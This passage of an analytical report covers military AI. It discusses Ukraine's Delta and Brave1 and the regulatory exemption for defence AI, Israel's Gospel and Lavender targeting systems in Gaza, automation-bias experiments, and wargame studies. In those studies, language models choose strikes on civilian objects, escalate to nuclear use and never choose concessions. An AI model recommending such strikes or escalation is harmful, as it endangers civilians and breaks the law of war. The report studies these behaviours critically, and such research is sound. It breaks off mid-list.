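Ukraine also asked its citizens for intelligence. *New Model Army* (Wagstaff, 2023) reports that the government adapted a tax app so that people could upload photographs, videos and other details of Russian troops to a military database. *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War* (Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues, 2025) describes a second channel, the chatbot eVorog ("e-enemy"), which the Ministry of Digital Transformation opened on Telegram. In the first days of the war, tips from residents who saw tanks pass their houses helped Honchar track the Russian advance.

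Shephard Media's *Ukraine taps into its citizens for ISTAR information* reports that the system's promoters said exaggerated fears about sharing data did more harm than any leak could have done. (ISTAR is military shorthand for finding and watching targets.) That was probably true for the army in the spring of 2022. But the people who sent the reports risked their legal protection from attack, which civilians lose while they take a direct part in hostilities. Sending a tank's position to a military database may count as direct participation.

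The ministry had invited civilians to report on the occupying army through Telegram, and its choice of that service also looked worse with time. In September 2024 the government banned Telegram on state-issued devices, warning that Russian forces could use it to track movements, send phishing messages or adjust missile strikes.

### What Palantir supplied

By February 2024 at least 18 American technology companies were directly supporting Ukraine, according to Bienvenue and colleagues. SpaceX provided communications through its Starlink satellites, and firms such as Maxar and Planet sold satellite images. Palantir supplied software to analyse the images. Its MetaConstellation program selects the most useful of the images that hundreds of commercial satellites take each day, often radar images that show troops or ships through cloud, according to *Ukraine's Secret Weapon*.

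How much of Ukraine's targeting depended on Palantir is unclear. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, has said the company is responsible for most of it. Bienvenue and colleagues point out that there is little independent evidence for this, and that companies like Palantir have a commercial interest in calling their products "battle-tested". But by May 2026, Litnarovych reports in *Easy-to-Use, Interactive, Adaptive*, Karp was saying that Palantir had helped build parts of the targeting system and that Ukrainian engineers and soldiers had largely shaped it. That fits better with CSIS's account, which credits Delta's main programs to volunteers, soldiers and the defence ministry. Palantir's official role has still grown. In 2026, according to UNITED24 Media, the company extended its work to the defence ministry, the armed forces and a military intelligence research institute.

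Bienvenue and colleagues see Delta as Ukraine's way of keeping some control for itself, though it only partly succeeds. Ukraine owns the software, but the data are stored on servers abroad, out of reach of Russian missiles, and frontline units mostly connect to those servers through Starlink.

### Brave1, and how one product reached the front

In April 2023 (July, according to CSIS), the government launched Brave1, a body that links developers with money, test sites and military units. The general staff lists the fields in which it wants new technology, and in 2024 it listed 12. A developer whose product fits one of these fields and passes a review by defence experts can apply for advice from the military, testing, and a grant of up to about $194,000.

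Most grants were far smaller. By September 2024 Brave1 had awarded 299 grants worth $6.5 million, an average of about $22,000. The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine* reports far fewer, just over 70 funded projects by early 2025, so the two figures may measure different things. Brave1's money mattered less than its contacts. Its 2024 budget was $36 million, while the state set aside $1.4 billion to buy drones.

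The Cairo Review also reports that lawyers and ethicists help assess every project for compliance with the law of war. This would be an important safeguard, similar to the legal weapons review that Ukraine must conduct as a party to Additional Protocol I. A longer CSIS account of Brave1 mentions only the defence experts. Without published reviews, outsiders cannot know how thorough the legal check is or whether it has ever stopped a product.

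Software also came into military use by routes other than Brave1. The video program Vezha began in the 411th battalion of the Territorial Defence Forces, known as Yastruby ("Hawks"). Its soldiers wanted drone crews, gunners and commanders to watch the same live video and discuss it as they watched. The defence ministry's innovation centre adopted and improved the program, then connected it to Delta in 2024. By then its users were picking out more than 4,000 objects a day in video from hundreds of drones. The centre then developed Avengers to automate part of this work. CSIS's account of this history does not mention Brave1.

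In June 2026 the government approved a procedure for licensing technology that soldiers have developed, with at least 25 per cent of the money going to the inventors, according to LB.ua's *Уряд підтримав новий порядок ліцензування оборонних технологій розроблених військовими* (2026).

### Official updates and informal tools

In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) distinguishes two ways software changes during a war. Developers with official approval update a system while troops are using it, or units adopt commercial or open-source tools without asking permission, which Kreps calls "shadow" adoption. Kreps's example of official updating is Delta, whose developers issued more than 30 releases in 2022, about one every 12 days.

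| | Official updates | Informal tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | One team can compare versions and withdraw a bad one, but has days to test each release | The unit tests the tool itself, in whatever conditions it happens to meet |
| Security | The ministry controls access, though a flaw reaches every user at once | Nobody vets the tool, and it may reveal locations or contacts |
| Accountability | A central log can show which version ran and what it displayed | Records lie scattered across private phones, and commanders may not know that the tool exists |

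Soldiers used informal tools such as Telegram and WhatsApp to coordinate attacks because they were easy to use, but this left a record of who had contacted whom, which Russia could exploit. Kreps expects public AI services to create the same danger.

But the two categories are less distinct than Kreps suggests. Kreps describes Delta as a top-down program that NATO sponsored and the Ukrainian defence ministry backed. NATO did help fund it, but volunteers also spent years giving the map to soldiers while the army kept using paper. Vezha, too, was one battalion's private tool before it became official. A strict ban on informal software would have stopped both, so the army needed a way to find the good tools early and bring them under control.

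Kreps recommends offering soldiers approved alternatives, which Ukraine had already started to do. Many Ukrainian soldiers fight with their own or donated phones. The Delta team built a protected area for these phones that holds 68 vetted applications and that the military can wipe if a phone is lost. Its use was voluntary as of late 2024. Kreps also wants every AI recommendation to include a timestamp, the model version, the threshold applied and the supporting evidence.

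The ICRC wants a new legal review whenever a system's function changes, which is hard to reconcile with frequent releases. No lawyer could review all of Delta every 12 days, and most updates would not need it. A workable rule would require a review for a new model that recognises soldiers, but not for a new chat window.

### The White Paper of 2024

In autumn 2023, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation set out a plan for regulating AI. Ukrinform's *Ukraine develops AI regulation roadmap* reported that the ministry would first offer businesses voluntary tools and promised a law like the EU's AI Act later. The ministry's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine*, a consultation paper without legal force, gave the details in June 2024.

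For two or three years companies would have no new obligations. They could use a "regulatory sandbox", in which officials and experts help check a product against the future rules. They would also get a method for assessing effects on human rights, a labelling scheme and model codes of conduct. The ministry's reasons were mostly practical. Binding rules need a regulator with staff and money, and a country at war was very unlikely to pay for one. The ministry also preferred to learn from other countries' mistakes.

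The ministry did not intend to propose any regulation of military AI, because limits in Ukrainian law alone would put the country at a disadvantage against an aggressor that would not adopt them. "We should not limit such AI products", wrote Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, in the foreword. The ministry did want rules for the responsible use of military AI, but only international ones, set out in a new convention or in changes to existing treaties, with an effective mechanism to check that states comply.

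The law of war still applies in full to Ukraine's forces, and the White Paper says that the lack of an AI law excuses nobody from existing legislation, such as the rules on personal data. Ukraine also supports the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, the only AI-related regulatory initiative that CSIS found the defence ministry involved in. But none of these instruments sets a limit on how often a program like Avengers may be wrong or specifies who has to check it.

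### The European exclusions

The International Bar Association's *Regulation of artificial intelligence* notes that the exemption is in line with European practice. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A system built for the army therefore comes under the Act if the police later use it for ordinary law enforcement.

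The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and Ukraine has since signed it. The convention does not cover defence either, as Komersant's *Security and transparency* points out. States also need not apply it to national security, but in that area they are still expected to follow international human rights law.

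The EU and Ukraine have different reasons for these exclusions. The EU's treaties leave national security to member governments, and according to the AI Act's preamble, international law is the more suitable framework for lethal force. Ukraine's ministry agrees about international law, but its main reason is fear of falling behind Russia. The practical effect is the same, so Ukraine could copy the whole EU Act without bringing Delta's battlefield use under it.

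### Survival against oversight

The case for the exemption is based on how fast the war changes. Russian forces once took a month or more to counter a Ukrainian innovation, but executives in Ukraine's defence industry told CSIS that the delay has sometimes fallen to two or three days. At that pace, a tool could become obsolete before a months-long approval procedure ended. Dzvin illustrates the risk of relying only on the official process.

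That argument is stronger against slow procedures than against rules in general. CSIS lists the obstacles that the government removed for drone makers: a 1 per cent cap on profits, approvals from the security service, and export-control papers for imported parts. None of these concerned whether software recognises a target correctly, so Ukraine's success in removing them does not show how much a limit on false alarms would have hindered developers. Not every rule would help Russia, either. Testing whether Delta's frames mark Ukrainian vehicles as Russian would mainly protect Ukrainian crews.

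Critics of the exemption worry about what will happen to the data and tools after the war. The Cairo Review describes an interior ministry bill for a national video surveillance system. Cameras in streets, schools, businesses and clinics would identify people by their faces, and the ministry could keep their personal data for up to 15 years. The bill concerns public safety and has no direct link to Delta, but Ukrainians who have grown used to mass data collection may find such a system less shocking than they would have in 2021. The Cairo Review warns that a later government could turn wartime tools on journalists or opponents, and that buyers in countries with weaker laws could do the same.

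Another objection is that Ukraine depends on foreign companies. Bienvenue and colleagues argue that firms such as Palantir keep control over the systems they supply, and cite analysts who fear that these firms could switch political sides if that were better for business. Regulation could address part of this, for example by requiring suppliers to hand over logs and data in a usable form, but it could not give Ukraine its own satellites.

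On balance, Ukraine had good reasons in 2024 to keep its front-line software out of a civilian approval system that it lacked the resources to run, but much weaker reasons for setting no minimum requirements at all. The ministry cited the invasion to justify the exemption but named no date or condition for ending it.

### The law in 2025 and 2026

The civilian part of the plan has since changed. In June 2025 Fedorov was still saying that Ukraine would not simply copy the European acts, according to NV's *Ukraine will not mirror EU AI rules* (2025). A year later the ministry announced that it was moving from the voluntary stage to work on a binding law aligned with the EU's. SUD.UA's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* (2026) reports that the working group has more than 100 members. The sandbox had received 90 applications in a year, and experts had audited 15 products.

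The group is due to prepare the law during 2026. Because the group is following the EU Act, its text will presumably leave out defence too. The legal scholar Oleksii Kostenko criticised this approach in *Щит має бути дешевшим за меч*, published by ZN.UA in August. Kostenko wrote that the European law suits a world where AI recommends music and assesses loan applications, while Ukraine's AI guides drones to columns of lorries 100 kilometres behind the front. Kostenko wants Ukraine to base its rules on its own experience.

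Apart from the licensing procedure for soldiers, the new rules for military technology mainly concern money and cooperation. In June 2026, parliament's national security committee backed a bill on defence innovation for its first reading (Chernenko, 2026, *Комітет ВР підтримав законопроєкт про оборонні інновації*). That summer the government approved terms for Brave International, under which Ukraine and partner countries pay equal shares into joint grants. According to *Новые правила разработки оружия в Украине с партнерами*, every jointly funded project must now be tested on a Ukrainian platform, Test in Ukraine.

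## 2023 to 2025: target recommendation systems in Gaza

In Ukraine, AI mostly searched drone video for vehicles and soldiers near a front line. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had the harder problem of finding members of armed groups among about 2.3 million people in Gaza. The war there began on 7 October 2023, when gunmen led by Hamas killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240.

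Two Israeli decision-support tools became well known. The *Gospel* (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other physical objects to attack, while *Lavender* deals with people. Outsiders know of them mainly through the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed anonymous Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. The IDF confirms that both tools exist but denies much of what the officers said.

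### The Gospel and the supply of targets

*‘A mass assassination factory’*, published by +972 Magazine in November 2023, draws on accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. Some of them said that the air force had run out of targets of military value after three weeks of fighting in 2014 and again after ten days in 2021. In 2019 the army set up a division to produce targets faster with AI. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the division's "machine" produced 100 new targets a day in 2021, compared with the 50 a year the army had once produced.

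The Gospel, which the IDF first used operationally in 2021, combines data from many sources and recommends places to strike. According to the officers, these include the homes of suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Each target file gives the number of civilians an attack would probably kill. Under an order called "Collateral Damage 5", staff could approve every target for which that number was five or less. Someone looked at each target before an attack, but a former officer said this did not have to take long. Another source said superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated.

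The investigation also collected the number of targets Israel struck in each of its operations in Gaza.

| Operation | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, up to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The daily rate tripled between 2021 and 2023. Israel already had the Gospel in 2021, when the rate was lower than in 2012, so the software alone cannot explain the increase. Policy had also changed. A security official who had worked on earlier operations said that in those operations the army did not regularly mark the homes of junior Hamas members. The official understood that the army could now mark members' homes regardless of rank.

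About half of the targets in the first five days, 1,329 out of 2,687, were what the army calls "power targets", such as high-rises, universities and banks. Sources who had worked on such strikes in the past said the aim was to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. The air force's chief of staff said all the attacks had a legitimate military target. An algorithm might help link one floor of a tower to Hamas, but commanders chose to make towers a priority.

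The pressure for more targets came from Israel's leadership. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) cites a Yedioth Ahronoth report of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said the army had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. Ben Daniel argues that leaders already intended mass killing and that AI supplied the means. The sequence of events fits his argument, but nobody outside the IDF knows how many of the 15,000 targets came from the Gospel.

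### Lavender, from surveillance data to a strike

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (April 2024) relies on six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. They said the Lavender system used data from mass surveillance to give almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

Human Rights Watch (2024) explains how this scoring probably works, using a February 2023 talk by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The talk described a tool "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch believes was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The method, *positive-unlabelled learning*, starts with a list of known militants and a much larger group of people whose status is unknown. The algorithm looks for traits that the known militants share, then scores everyone else by how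 closely they match. A 2021 book by the unit's commander gives examples of such traits, such as belonging to a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses.

Many people in a war zone change phones and addresses for innocent reasons. The training data also contains no confirmed civilians, so someone has to check a sample by hand to estimate how many civilians the model wrongly flags.

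According to the officers, army staff examined several hundred of Lavender's targets about two weeks into the war and found that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then let officers adopt its lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. The wrongly marked people included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

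Officers also chose the score above which a person became a target. A senior officer, whom the article calls B., said that on days without enough targets they attacked at a lower threshold. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people. If 90 per cent of them were militants, that would be about 33,300, more than the roughly 30,000 members Israel thought Hamas had. Even counting Islamic Jihad's fighters, Lavender would have had to find almost every fighter in Gaza to reach that number. It is more likely that the 90 per cent no longer held at the peak, or that "militant" had come to include people who did not fight. B. said that when the army used a broader definition, the software began to mark civil defence workers and police.

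Several officers said that before bombing the home of a suspected junior militant, they had to check the target's identity only by confirming that he was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on this for each target. *The Fog of AI War* (Csernatoni, 2026) gives 20 seconds as the average for all analysts, but in the original article B. was describing only his own practice.

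Other software then tracked the marked people. One program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a target entered his family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the IDF uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm any other technical details. The officers said the army preferred to attack people at home because they were easier to find there. Three said it used only unguided bombs against junior targets, to save more expensive bombs.

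Two sources said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks. On several occasions it accepted more than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander. One source said the army authorised the deaths of about 300 civilians to kill Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander, on 17 October 2023. A resident recalled rescuers pulling around 50 bodies from the rubble on the first day, and the search went on for five days.

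The accounts are not fully consistent. One officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two. But other sources said that the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and one said that the tracking system did not include everyone Lavender had marked until a few weeks later. B. said that the number of acceptable civilian deaths fell from 15 to five after the first week and later rose again. Officers in different units could easily have seen different things, but the differences matter for estimating how many deaths involved Lavender.

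### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF rejects the central claims. It told +972 Magazine that its tools are only "auxiliary" and that an analyst must independently examine every target. In a statement published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it called some of the claims "baseless in fact" and said that others reflected a misunderstanding of its directives and international law.

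In that statement, the IDF said it has no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed militants whom the army may attack. It said that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets and that Israel's policy on this did not change during the war. According to the IDF, commanders assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually, using all the information available at the time. It said they choose weapons to suit the target and its surroundings, and that the "clear majority" of munitions are precision-guided. The IDF also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

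The IDF (2024) published a longer account that June, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, and last updated it in October 2026. It describes three human decisions. An analyst who receives a suggestion from the Gospel must examine the evidence behind it and decide whether the object is a military objective. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. A separate operational commander then decides whether to strike, after considering legal and humanitarian advice. The analyst may not rely on the Gospel alone, or treat a person's presence in Lavender as enough to identify them as a terrorist. The IDF says the tools make intelligence more accurate and reduce errors.

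Some of the disagreement may come from the gap between rules and practice. The IDF mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did during weeks of intense pressure. The procedures could have required a full examination while staff in a busy operations room accepted a glance. Both sides could then be telling the truth as they see it, although the officers also say that the army formally approved the shortcut.

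The denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is harder to accept. In the 2023 talk, the Unit 8200 officer said "we rank the results and determine the threshold", and credited the system with identifying commanders of Hamas missile squads. The talk contradicts the denial unless that tool is unrelated to Lavender and the IDF has since abandoned it. The IDF also boasted in November 2023 that the Gospel helped it "produce targets at a fast pace". *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), published on the legal blog Opinio Juris, observes that the IDF does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

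### False alarms and review time: an invented example

Civilians far outnumber fighters, as aircraft outnumbered missiles over Iraq in 2003, so even an accurate classifier can flag many civilians. In an example with invented numbers, which do not describe Lavender, a territory has 1,000,000 people, of whom 20,000 are fighters. A classifier finds 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

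- Fighters flagged: 90 per cent of 20,000 = 18,000
- Civilians flagged: 1 per cent of 980,000 = 9,800
- Everyone flagged: 27,800, of whom 35 per cent are civilians

The classifier in the example finds 90 per cent of fighters, whereas the officers reported that 90 per cent of Lavender's sampled targets were correct. To match Lavender's reported result, the classifier could wrongly flag only 2,000 civilians, or about one in 490.

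Lowering the threshold raises the share of civilians on the list. Suppose the classifier now finds 95 per cent of the fighters but also flags 3 per cent of everyone else. The change adds 1,000 fighters and 19,600 civilians to the list, making civilians 61 per cent of the total. A 90 per cent result from one sample is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of later lists if officers keep moving the threshold.

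The army could still remove the civilians by checking the list. Checking the original 27,800 people would take 154 hours at 20 seconds each, or about 4,630 hours at ten minutes each. Fifty analysts working ten-hour days could finish the longer check in a little over nine days. Ten minutes may not be enough to establish that someone is a fighter, but it would allow a reviewer to look at why the software had flagged him. Even if half the wrongly flagged people were women, checking only for sex would leave 4,900 civilian men on the list.

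### What the software did and what people decided

Even if the officers' accounts are entirely accurate, people made most of the decisions that determined how many civilians died in Gaza. Both investigations are nevertheless often cited as evidence that machines chose whom to kill there.

| Step | The software's part, according to the officers | What people decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Learned which traits known militants share | Whom to label as a militant |
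| Scoring | Rated almost everyone in Gaza | To apply the tool to the whole population |
| Listing | Listed those above the threshold | Where to put the threshold, and when to lower it |
| Checking | None | To check only that the target was male |
| Locating | Reported when a target entered his home | To attack junior militants at home |
| Striking | Estimated the number of civilians in the house | Which bomb to use and how many deaths to accept |

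Most of the harm in this account would have occurred even with a perfect classifier. An officer called A. described a typical calculation as one Hamas member and ten civilians in a house. If the strike killed everyone in the house, ten of the eleven dead would be civilians, even though the software had correctly identified the Hamas member.

Choosing Lavender's training data was also a human decision, though it looks technical. A source who worked with the system's data scientists said that they included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, in the data on militants. The model would then learn to look for people who communicate like civil defence workers.

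The software still mattered because it made a policy of attacking every junior member far faster to carry out. Before the war, officers had to gather evidence on each person they wanted to kill, confirm his rank, find his address and learn when he was home. That was feasible for a few dozen senior commanders but not for tens of thousands of junior members. Automation also let fairly junior officers make large decisions. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

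Some of the officers defended the system. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another said that there was no time in war to investigate every junior militant, so the army had to accept some error. The IDF went further and told the Washington Post, in a statement reprinted by the NZ Herald, that the tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made the process more accurate. Software could do this if the army used the time it saved to examine doubtful cases, but by the officers' account, the army used that time to attack more people.

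### Legal analysis and later testimony

The law of war allows Israel to attack Hamas fighters, and A. agreed that killing a Hamas soldier was clearly legitimate. The legal dispute is about how sure the army was that a person was a fighter, and how many other people it was willing to kill. Human Rights Watch argues that Lavender's method reverses the presumption that a person is a civilian, because it casts suspicion on people who have done nothing threatening. The organization also says that phone location data is too imprecise to show that a particular person is in a particular building.

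A numerical limit on civilian deaths is not unlawful in itself. US forces fighting Islamic State also used one, and General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that campaign, has said it was typically zero when the target was a low-level commander. A strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command. With a limit of that kind, officers know when to ask a superior, and somebody still has to weigh the attack. The Israeli officers described a fixed allowance for junior targets with no such weighing, which would be very hard to reconcile with the rule of proportionality. The IDF says it never makes these assessments by category.

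Estimates of civilian harm also depend on knowing who is nearby. Israel divided Gaza into 620 blocks and tracked more than a million phones to see how many residents had left each block. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be data from this system in the source code of an IDF website, apparently published by mistake. The population figures in the data were consistent with a ten-year-old census. Power cuts and damaged phone networks would have made the tracking less reliable, and a block could look empty if its residents' phones had stopped working.

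In 2026, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak reached the firmer legal conclusion that Lavender violates the law of war. They discussed their analysis with the German site netzpolitik.org in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). Their conclusion is only as strong as the public evidence of how the army used Lavender. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, judges that the IDF used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully verify the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders.

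More officers have since spoken. The documentary *NAZA*, named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, premiered in Venice in September 2026. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) reports that the film uses testimony from 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel and earlier reporting. In *‘NAZA’*, its makers Abraham and Szor (2026) describe the killing of civilians as calculated and intentional, which places the blame on people more than on faulty software. The Jerusalem Post responded in *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* with an interview about how the IDF uses AI to assess and reduce civilian harm.

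Testimony from twenty-four witnesses is stronger evidence than testimony from six, but it is not fully independent confirmation. Abraham made the film and wrote both original investigations, and some of the same people may have spoken to him more than once.

Outsiders have not been able to verify the most important facts: which strikes used either tool, what thresholds applied on a given day, how long most reviews took and how often reviewers refused a target. By February 2026 Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths, and nobody can say how many followed a software recommendation. If the IDF kept logs, it could settle much of this by letting independent investigators examine them.

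### From autonomous weapons to decision support

Before these reports, public debate about military AI was mostly about autonomous weapons. The day after the Lavender investigation appeared, Fortune (2024) wrote that warnings had concentrated on "Terminator-style" weapons, while Israel had reportedly used AI to recommend people for killing. Some lawyers had already begun to discuss such systems. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond The Headlines* (2024), published in February, discussed Israel's tools as part of a growing field of military AI that is not itself a weapon.

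A treaty that banned autonomous weapons completely would have allowed everything the officers described, because a person approved each attack. A human review of only 20 seconds would have been enough to comply.

This moved the argument from whether a human is present to what that human can do. Researchers have begun to test automation bias in military settings, and the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026 raised similar questions about American targeting. Csernatoni, writing after the Iran war began, wants European armies to adopt something close to the ICRC's "tactical patience". That would require commanders to accept fewer targets, whereas B. remembered his superiors shouting for more.

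## 2024 to 2026: experiments on human review and on language models in crises

Governments that use AI in targeting usually respond to critics by pointing out that a person approves each attack. Few experiments have tested how well people catch the software's mistakes in military tasks. In those experiments, most participants kept a correct answer when AI advice contradicted it, but they could check their answers far more easily than an analyst can check a target in Gaza.

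### The aircraft experiment

The largest study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024), tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they saw a partly hidden aircraft for 10 or 7 seconds. In each test round they answered, received a recommendation and could then change their answer.

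The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its recommendation was right or wrong. This produced eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

Participants changed their answer after 23 per cent of recommendations. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. The estimate for the highest group is based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. Other effects were small. Harder rounds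 raised the rate by 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as well tested raised it by 1.7.

These figures measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them. Half of the recommendations were correct, so changing an answer was often justified. Participants also had good reason to take advice, because on average they got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing.

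### The same task at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, come closer to measuring automation bias itself. In May 2025 they gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. They analysed the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

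When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3 per cent of rounds and the public in 18.2 per cent. The paper's main figures are lower, at 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, apparently because they also count rounds in which the AI was right. Even the higher figures understate how readily people gave up correct answers, because they include rounds in which the person's first answer was already wrong. If participants' first answers were as accurate in these rounds as in the practice rounds, the public gave up about one correct answer in three and the cadets about one in nine.

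Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that they were more likely to distrust good advice than to follow bad advice. This is doubtful. The analysis covers 516 cadet rounds, almost exactly the number expected if it included every easy round with AI advice. The AI would have been right in about 258 of them, and cadets left their answer unchanged in 229. But cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, so most of those 229 answers were probably correct already. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from participants' confidence in their first answer.

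People can reject good advice. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

Military education may explain why the cadets did better than the public, since West Point teaches all its students about AI and decision-making. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for practice scores and knowledge of AI. But the cadets were not randomly assigned to the training, and they took the test three years after the public did. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove what caused the difference.

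Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. Kahn and colleagues count this as well-calibrated trust, but that adviser was right no more often than the other one. The cadets were trusting a description, and an officer could make the same mistake with a supplier's claims.

### From the experiment to a targeting cell

A targeting cell, the staff who prepare and check targets, works under different conditions, and several of them would probably make automation bias worse.

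- Participants committed themselves to an answer before they saw the advice. A targeting analyst often starts from the software's recommendation.
- The advice was right only half the time. A research review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate, because they stop checking.
- The picture contained the answer. No picture can show whether a man belongs to an armed group, and finding out may take hours of other intelligence work.
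- Participants worked alone, with nobody demanding more targets.

Other differences would help real analysts, who know their subject, can ask colleagues and lawyers, and may have much longer than ten seconds. The experiments therefore make it likely that automation bias also occurs in targeting cells, but they cannot show how often. They also tested only one form of the bias, following a wrong recommendation. An analyst may also overlook a family in a courtyard because the software did not mark them, and neither study could measure that.

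Neither study compared reviews lasting seconds with reviews lasting minutes, although critics of rushed reviews worry most about time. One Israeli officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each Lavender target. The best evidence on time comes from medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathologists, who were experts in their task, and found automation bias in about 7 per cent of cases. The pathologists relied on the AI more under time pressure. Even so, they were reluctant to accept a suggestion that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestion was right. This is another reason to have reviewers form their own view before they see the software's.

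### Language models in invented wars

A reviewer can only choose among the options presented, and language models have begun to help write them. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) gives the example of Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to draft operations plans and orders with such models. A team including Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril won the contract in March 2025.

Research on how language models behave in a crisis began with simple wargames. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let several models run imaginary nations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models escalated suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and that in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States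 and China. Their study said the models "can be more aggressive", as quoted in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), but later papers sometimes report that the models were much more aggressive than the experts. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because the models they tested are several generations old.

Drinkall's benchmark measures what the models choose to attack. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 acted as nations in 90 simulated crises across three regions, picking actions from a fixed catalogue. All three chose strikes on civilian objects, which violate the rule of distinction, and their breach rates ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. Drinkall also assigned strikes a simulated civilian casualty value, which rose on average from 16.5 early in the simulations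 to 27.7 late in them.

A staff that used one of these models for planning would have to catch more or fewer unlawful proposals depending on which model it chose, and more of the deadliest ones as a crisis went on. Drinkall presents the work as a proof of concept and does not claim to predict how models adapted for military use would behave. A military version could, for example, block any proposal to hit a site on the no-strike list, the register of protected places such as hospitals.

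### Nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, with two models per game. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne ran 21 games with 329 turns in total.

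- In 95 per cent of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack.
- No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. The most accommodating choice was to return to the starting position.
- All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower nuclear option, and a random "accident" built into the game raised it to the maximum.

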